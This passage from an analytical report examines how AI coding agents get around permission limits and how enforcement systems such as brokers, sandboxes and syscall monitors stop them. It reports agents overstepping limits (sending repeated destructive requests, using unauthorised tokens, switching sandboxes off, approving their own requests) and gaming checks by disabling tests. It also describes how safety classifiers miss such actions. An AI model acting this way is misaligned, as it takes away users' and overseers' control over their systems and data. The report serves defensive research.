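Dhuri also tested a destructive shortcut and a planted instruction in the same three conditions. Across all three boundaries, agents tried to cross in 5 of the 90 gated runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 7 of the 45 ungated runs, an agent sent a forbidden request that reached the test service. OpenCode made all five gated attempts and six of the seven ungated ones.

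Those totals overstate how often agents found a route unprompted, because in 3 of the 5 gated attempts and 3 of the 7 ungated ones the agent was following planted instructions. Excluding the planted-instruction tests, agents tried to cross the limit in 2 of 60 gated runs and 4 of 30 ungated runs. In 3 of those 4 ungated runs, the agent tried the destructive shortcut and the service itself refused the request. The documentation described that shortcut as an emergency procedure, so it is less clear that the agent had reason to think it was off limits.

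One gated run fits the definition better. OpenCode had a rules file requiring a second person to confirm any destructive action. It sent seven requests to the destructive address anyway, even though the refusals identified the gate blocking those requests. OpenCode cited the rule in its final message.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with no file and with the rules file took place only with the gate, although they were meant to take place both with and without it. The study therefore cannot show whether a rules file changes how often agents cross these boundaries when nothing stops them. The samples are also small. Each agent ran each project only once per condition, and one attempt in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 32%.

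A side result at the destructive boundary is consistent with Lim and Neo's findings. In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With a rule against using credentials it had not been given for the task, no such token reached the service in five runs, though the gate blocked one attempt.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers can observe far more real use than outside researchers, but they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes entries from an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case, an agent met a login error and began searching settings and environment variables for other credentials. In another, a check failed before new software went live, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, and says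 that it documented the pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

Besides the sandbox escapes mentioned earlier, Anthropic has seen models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It says capable models often reach a goal by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". This report defines a workaround as a way past a known limit. Getting past an unwritten restriction doesn't fit that definition, so the quoted phrase covers more than disobedience. The short account of the sandbox escapes doesn't make clear what the models had been told.

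Newer system cards describe similar behavior. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's report of "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal. They also quote OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond its authorization to keep a task running. In one case, a user asked it only to keep a job alive, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. Moonshot says Kimi K3 can be too proactive when it meets minor problems or unclear requests.

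Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading the checks on their work in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions (about 170). Some agents merged changes into a project's main version without authorization, and some reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a much higher rate of overeager behavior, 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. Its scenarios were designed to provoke such behavior, so the figure shows how agents respond under difficult conditions but gives little indication of how often users meet the problem.

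### How well auto mode catches overeager actions

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to stop such actions without asking the user about each one. A separate classifier model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. After a block, the harness instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

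In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed change did not authorize overwriting the project's history. People reviewing logs for unprompted workarounds have the same difficulty deciding what a user asked for.

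Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly measures how often people refuse dangerous commands, which approval rates alone could not show. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

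The gap is too large to dismiss, but it may be smaller in real work. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad approval could not damage anything of their own. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like reasonable problem-solving.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

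Changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks built with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The 7% covers deliberate attacks, so it can't replace the 17% for overeager actions.

One of the actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic was Claude's attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive failed. Nobody had asked for the public copy, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether anyone had told Claude to keep the report private. Without that detail, it is impossible to tell whether this was an unprompted workaround or a careless response to an error.

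### Persistence, misunderstanding or disregard

These results could have three explanations. An agent may treat a limit like any other obstacle because developers train agents to persist until a task is finished. It may misunderstand what it is permitted to do or what a protection covers. Or it may go ahead even though the limit appears clearly in its working text.

The models' wording supports persistence as the explanation. In the locked-file runs, Lim and Neo found that models described the error as something to "clear" or "fix", and in one run Kimi K3 tried six ways around it. Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks contributed to Kimi K3's behavior. In a small trial of Claude Code by Jha and colleagues, an agent discovered a network block, stopped and wrote down what it had found. A mode that keeps an agent working toward a goal then prompted it to continue, and the agent got around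 the block.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decision by Kimi K3 in Codex. The user had asked it to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. The model recognized that this would expose customer data and considered pausing, but it reasoned that Codex's instruction to work autonomously ruled out stopping to ask, and it published the files. In another run, it interpreted the instruction differently and stopped. This was not an unprompted workaround, because the user had requested the harmful change, but it shows how such an instruction can affect what an agent does after recognizing a risk.

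Such instructions do not have the same effect on every model. Feng and colleagues note that Codex tells agents to keep going until they have solved the problem, while Mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, does not. Nine models ran in both. For eight of them, the share of tasks that led to harm differed by about five percentage points or less, and for four of those by less than three. The exception was GLM-5.3, which caused harm in 77.0% of tasks in Codex and 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent. The two harnesses differ in many other ways, so even that gap may have another cause.

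Other failures come from misunderstanding. In another V3AST-Bench task, an agent had to rename some data files with a supplied program. It noticed that the program looked suspicious and tested it on copies of the files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The agent didn't understand that a folder of copies doesn't restrict where a program can write, and the program left ten junk files in the real workspace. In a run with a different model, the agent gave the program a temporary folder as its filesystem root, and the writes that Feng and colleagues observed stayed inside it.

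If an agent works around a limit because it misunderstands it, explaining the limit should stop the workaround. This happened with GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the locked-file test when Lim and Neo added the rule, which suggests that in most of their earlier runs the models had mistaken a deliberate lock for a fault. Persistence alone explains this less well, because the task was just as unfinished with the rule as without it.

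But misunderstanding does not explain everything those models did. In one run without the rule, Terra tried to restore write permission and failed. It then found a flag that was keeping the file locked, removed it, and never told the user. Such a flag is rarely set by accident, so the agent had good reason to ask first.

Disregard best describes the Kimi K3 runs in which the model repeated the rule and then broke it, and the Transluce sessions in which agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. These cases are a minority, and in the controlled tests they are concentrated in particular models. Persistence could still be an underlying cause, since training that rewards finished tasks could teach a model to give too little weight to a rule it has read correctly.

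Writing a limit down takes little effort and helps prevent misunderstanding, but users can't rely on it to stop an agent that already has the rule and disregards it.

### How much of the evidence concerns path aliases

Most of these studies are about boundaries other than path limits, such as file permissions, network addresses, credentials and tests. The 2026 break-ins during cybersecurity tests also involved a different boundary, as OpenAI and Anthropic models crossed from test systems into real ones over a network. None of the studies measured how often an agent that has read a path rule looks for a symlink, a hard link or another name for the same file.

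A few individual cases come closer to showing that agents find other routes unprompted. According to the Mythos 5 system card, as Lim and Neo quote it, the model got past a block on Git by creating a shell alias that the user had not asked for, but the card describes such attempts as rare. In a demonstration that Ona (2026) published in March, Claude Code reached a forbidden program by another path and, when the sandbox blocked that, switched the sandbox off. Ona says it used no adversarial prompting, but it published the demonstration to introduce its own blocking product, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

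Other agents reached the same contents without using an alias. In one of the locked-file runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the file's contents into a new file with different ownership and deleted the original. The lock applied only to the original file, so the copy was not locked. In a run by Jha and colleagues, an agent that lacked permission to read a file found the file's secret in the environment variables and returned it without opening the file.

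The model in Li and colleagues' tests also switched tools, from Gemini CLI's file tool to the shell, rather than using another name for the file. The tester had asked it to write the file.

Anthropic's published results for auto mode don't show whether agents find path workarounds unprompted. The results don't separate these workarounds from other dangerous actions, and auto mode's classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project folder.

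Researchers could measure this directly by repeating Lim and Neo's comparison with a path rule in place of the lock. They would give agents the same tasks with and without a written rule against reading one file, in projects that already contained another name for that file. They would then have to separate agents that looked for the other name from those that came across it. An agent that opens a symlink during ordinary work may have nothing in its working text that connects the link with the forbidden file. By the definition, that agent has not worked around the rule, even though it has read the file the user wanted to protect.

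## Limits that check the file itself, and what they cost

A limit can avoid most problems with names by applying to the object instead. The program that enforces it works out which object a request would act on, decides whether to allow the action, and confirms when it acts that it has reached the same object. In the notation used for denylists, suppose that name n leads to object o when the program makes its decision, and that the system is in state s′ when it acts. The request should go ahead only if:

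*the policy permits the action on o, and res(n, s′) = o.*

The first part deals with aliases, because every name for a file leads to the same o. The second part deals with races.

Commey published a prototype built on this principle, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, in October 2026. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so it doesn't rely on the model detecting a prompt injection.

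### How the broker handles a request

The agent runs in a sandbox that Commey calls a cell. From there it can't read the contents of project files, start other programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that acts on its behalf. Suppose the agent asks to read config.txt, which is a symlink to the secrets file .env. The broker handles the request in six steps:

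1. It checks the request's digital signature to establish which cell sent it, and rejects requests that are too old or that it has already received.
2. It follows the symlink to .env, confirms that this file is in the workspace, and records the file's number and filesystem.
3. It applies its rules to .env. By default, reading a file that probably holds credentials requires a person's approval.
4. It holds the request and shows the reviewer that the agent wants to read .env. An approval covers this request, from this cell, for this file. It works once and expires after ten minutes.
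5. It opens each folder on the resolved path in turn, refusing any symlink, and checks that the file it reaches has the number it recorded.
6. It adds the result to a signed log, where it had already recorded the authorization before opening the file.

If a file has more than one hard link, the broker can't determine the file's other names, so it asks for approval before reading it. The reviewer sees the reason the agent gives for each request, but the broker doesn't use that reason when applying the rules.

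The broker treats other requests similarly. It parses a web address once, uses the result both to decide whether to allow the connection and to make it, and checks every redirect. When it starts a program, it runs the program in a sandbox whose rules it generates from the same policy. The program can't start others, so nothing the agent launched is still running when the broker handles the next request.

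Within the workspace, the default policy is still a denylist. Its 26 rules cover likely credentials and files that other programs run or take instructions from, and the broker allows any path that matches no rule. Resolving names makes each rule harder to get around, but someone still has to list the right files. A handoff through a kind of file that no rule covers would succeed.

### Results on 74 scripted attacks

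Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them with a script, without a model. After each one, a checker tested for actual effects, such as a secret reaching a server or a change to a file outside the workspace.

| Setup | Succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool allowlist | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| Broker, with the agent itself unconfined | 12 | 13 | 49 |
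| Full system | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The two attacks that beat the full system both disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted server. The broker scans outgoing requests for recognizable keys, but it can't detect every disguised one. As in the Claude Cowork case, the agent was allowed to contact the server but not to use it this way.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the system's advantage. Eleven attacks target signed requests or approvals, which the simpler setups don't have, and in another ten the agent acts directly instead of through its tools. Both simpler setups lost all 21. The full system still did much better on the other 53 attacks. It lost 2 and held 13, while the allowlist lost 45 and the allowlist with a sandbox lost 35.

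The command sandbox in the comparison was also Commey's approximation of those in real agents. It let commands read any file and applied no path rules inside the workspace, whereas Claude Code can apply a user's deny rules in its sandbox. A carefully configured product would probably have stopped more attacks.

The 14 requests held for approval were not blocked, so up to 16 of the 74 attacks would succeed if a reviewer approved all of them. This is a serious concern because the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Commey's prompts at least name the real file, but Commey did not study how well people judge them. Without the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded.

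When the agent itself was unconfined, ten more got through, including one in which the agent edited the broker's records to approve its own request. Anderson's requirement that every reference be checked therefore matters as much as how well the broker resolves paths.

Ten of the attacks recreated publicly disclosed incidents, including GhostApproval. The allowlist stopped none of them, and the command sandbox stopped four. The full system blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the affected products.

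### Eight flaws in the prototype

While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the system and fixed them all.

| What the system relied on | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The text of an approved file request | The name could lead to a different file by the time of use | Tie the approval to the file |
| The text of an approved Git commit | The changes included in the commit could differ | Tie the approval to the repository's state |
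| A resolved path | A folder on the path could become a symlink | Open one folder at a time, with no other program running |
| Rules for paths inside a protected folder | The folder itself could get its name later | Protect the folder's name too |
| The exact letters of a new file's name | Another program could ignore letter case when opening it | Ignore letter case in every rule |
| A file name inserted into the sandbox's rules | The sandbox could treat part of the name as a rule | Mark file names as plain text |
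| A hard-link check on direct requests | Programs started by the broker had no such check | Start no program while the workspace has hard-linked files |
| A Git setting meant to turn off outside programs | Ordinary comparisons of file versions failed | Use a different option |

All but the last were mismatches between a name and an object, the problem the system was designed to prevent. They arose in checks that the design had treated as internal. Commey also closed three gaps of other kinds, and writes that extending the set of attacks kept revealing new aliases.

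The result of 2 in 74 therefore applies only to the attacks Commey thought of and can't be used to estimate how many other attacks would succeed. One person designed both the system and the attacks, so attacks by an independent team would be a stronger test.

The prototype comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyze. Its own trusted code is 3,164 lines long, but it also relies on outside libraries and on the macOS kernel and sandbox.

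### What the broker costs

The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts. The simpler setups completed all 46. The full system failed when a program had to start a child process, create a Python virtual environment (a project's own copy of Python and its libraries), or read the project's environment configuration.

It completed only 4 of 7 longer workflows. One failure involved a virtual environment, and another involved a build that started child processes. In the third, the broker refused a form of Git commit that could include changes made after the review.

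The ban on child processes is the most serious restriction for a coding agent, because compilers and test runners start them constantly. But the ban helps prevent races, so a developer who lifted it would need another way to ensure that every process ends before the next request. Commey notes that Linux has a suitable mechanism, but the prototype runs only on macOS.

The system added little delay. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly to save a record that prevents anyone from reusing the request. Programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the system, while a model may need seconds to produce its next step. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run would hold up every other agent sharing it.

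Commey measured all of this on one small Python project, using scripted requests instead of a real agent. A real agent might often find another permitted way to finish a blocked task, or it might fail more often on a larger project.

### What other limits attach to

Other designs base a limit on something more reliable than the requested name. They include operating-system sandboxes; ShellPlan, which Li proposed as a defense alongside ParseGap; and YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a system that intercepts programs' requests to the operating system. Ona sells Veto, a tool that recognizes programs by their contents.

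| Approach | What the limit attaches to | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The resolved path | Correct in all 52 of Commey's path tests | Hard links |
| Landlock (Linux) | A folder and everything in it | With a second tool, no lasting changes in 116 cases | Can't exclude one file from an allowed folder |
| Leaving files out | The set of files the agent can reach | No name leads to a missing file | Files the task needs |
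| ShellPlan | A single reading of the command | Allowed 0 of 4,174 attack commands | Programs that run project code |
| AgentBouncer | Each request to the operating system | Attack success fell from 99.41% to 10.59% | Harm that one request doesn't reveal |
| YoloFS | Changes to files | Agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks | Secrets the agent has already read |
| Veto | A program's contents | Covers renamed and copied programs | Programs whose contents change |

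### Operating-system sandboxes and missing files

Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, resolves a path before comparing it with its rules, so a symlink doesn't get around them. Its rules can also protect a single file in an otherwise open folder. It doesn't catch hard links, which is why Commey's broker refuses to start a program if any file in the workspace has more than one hard link. This check also blocks projects with harmless hard links. SELinux labels would cover every hard link to a file, but someone has to maintain the labels.

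On Linux, Landlock grants access to a folder and everything below it, so it can't allow a whole workspace except .env. This is one reason Commey has not built a Linux version. A process also can't regain access that Landlock has taken away, so the user has to restart the process to allow another folder.

Landlock works well for broader limits. A read-only sandbox combining Landlock with bubblewrap, another Linux tool, prevented lasting changes in all 116 cases that Li ran inside it. Landlock did not cause the failures described earlier, in which approving a command removed the sandbox.

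Leaving a file out of the agent's environment is a simpler way to protect it. If the secrets file isn't there, no name the agent creates can lead to it, so the condition for a denylist holds automatically. Anthropic describes several suitable environments for Claude Code, including containers and separate virtual machines.

A program can sometimes use a credential that is kept outside its sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code's web version does this for Git. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy outside checks each Git request before adding the real credential. This approach doesn't help a test suite that needs a database password in a file, though the user could supply a password that works only for a test database.

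Stronger separation can make a product harder to run. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but this doesn't allow live monitoring.

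### A single reading of a command

To avoid the conflicting readings that ParseGap found, ShellPlan translates each command once into a list of programs, arguments and output files. It checks that list and directly starts the programs from it, so no shell interprets the text again. For 20 common tools, it accepts only arguments it has rules for.

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attack commands in ParseGap. In a separate test with ten models, 62 of 90 attack runs succeeded without a checker and none succeeded with ShellPlan. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 93 to 74 out of 100.

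Most of that loss was among the four smaller, weaker models, which completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks with the checker and 33 without it. The six most capable models completed 56 of 60 with the checker and all 60 without it. Four of each model's ten tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the total overstates the loss on ordinary work. The six most capable models completed all six of the standard development tasks with the checker.

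In recorded sessions from real agents, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection. It accepted none of the 108 in another, because every command there began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

ShellPlan also can't control what a project's own code does once it runs. When Li allowed test runs, 44 of 398 approved steps had effects that the reference policy prohibited, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan needed repeated repairs too. Li's audits found 14 security flaws in two earlier versions, and a third audit found one remaining case in which ShellPlan failed to recognize protected Git files.

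### Decisions on system calls

A process makes a system call to have the operating system open a file, start a program or connect to a network. AgentBouncer pauses these calls while it checks whether to allow them. It can therefore stop a harmful action hidden in a script even if the command that started the script looked harmless.

In an average task without an attack, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions. Preset rules and stored answers settled all but about eight of them. A language model decided the rest by judging how necessary and safe each action was for the user's task.

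Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks that used planted instructions, malicious tools, and poisoned scripts and repositories. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, with 36 attacks still succeeding. Without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks, about the same as the 71.47% it solved unsupervised. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

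The results support checking before an action takes effect. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that reviews events after they happen and stops the process responsible, let 33.82% of attacks succeed. In 24 cases, it stopped the process only after all the damage was done.

Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved actions that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In two cases, a stored approval covered too much. The model also isn't shown what a program writes to a file, so it may approve a harmful change to a settings file. Code that runs only after the session ends can also look harmless, which makes handoffs possible.

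AgentBouncer uses paths to make decisions about files. Janus, which also paused system calls, had trouble when a path changed after the check. Joos and Pradel built their attacks around harmful actions, so their results provide little evidence about aliases or races.

### Changes that wait for review

YoloFS lets an agent's commands run but keeps their changes apart from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state.

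Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder, which the agent considered normal. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one.

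The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected change was easier to spot than in a large project. A list of changed files could still help in a case like GhostApproval, because a write through a misleading symlink should appear under the name of the file it changed. But the user has to read the list and understand why the change matters.

YoloFS can't undo the reading of a secret or retrieve data that has left the computer, so it uses path rules for sensitive reads and asks the user when a rule requires a decision. As with other path rules, these can miss a file opened through a hard link, which gives the same file another path.

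### Recognizing a program by its contents

A content rule identifies a file by its hash, a short value calculated from all the file's bytes. Ona explains that Veto calculates a program's hash when something tries to start it, so a blocked program stays blocked even if an agent renames it, copies it or reaches it through symlinks. The operating system's kernel checks and starts the same open file, so an agent can't swap in a different file between the two steps.

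A hash check catches copies of a file, which a check on the file's number misses. But the hash changes when someone edits the file, while the number can stay the same, so hashes suit installed programs better than secrets files or source code. Ona warns that Veto may not always notice a changed program and update its rule. Veto also allows a program to start if an internal error prevents the kernel from calculating the hash.

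### Whether strict limits get switched off

People turn off limits that get in the way of their work. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or graphics processors, while others left important files exposed. In one Claude Code report, the sandbox made an exception for Git but not for the program Git used to connect to a server, so users had to disable the sandbox entirely to publish their code.

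In another report, a Cursor user turned off protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Users who tire of permission prompts can instead turn on a setting that skips them all, but Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations.

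But a strict limit can also make an agent less annoying to use. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which would take a developer from 50 prompts a day to eight. Claude Code needs fewer prompts because the operating system enforces the limits.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not how many tasks the sandbox prevented or how many users kept it on. The complaints don't show either number, because people whose sandbox works well have little reason to file a report.

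How much a policy lowers task success depends heavily on what it forbids. The strictest policy in *Permission Denied* lowered success by about seven percentage points. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and refused everything outside its preset rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. That version blocked every edit to the project, so its result is weak evidence of how a policy that protects only a few files would affect task success.

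Users also need a way to loosen a limit that is too strict while keeping the others. Rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox, as many agents offer to do, removes every file restriction to fix one. YoloFS instead asks the user about the specific path and lets them save a rule for it. In 112 routine tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code on its own, and both completed nearly all the tasks.
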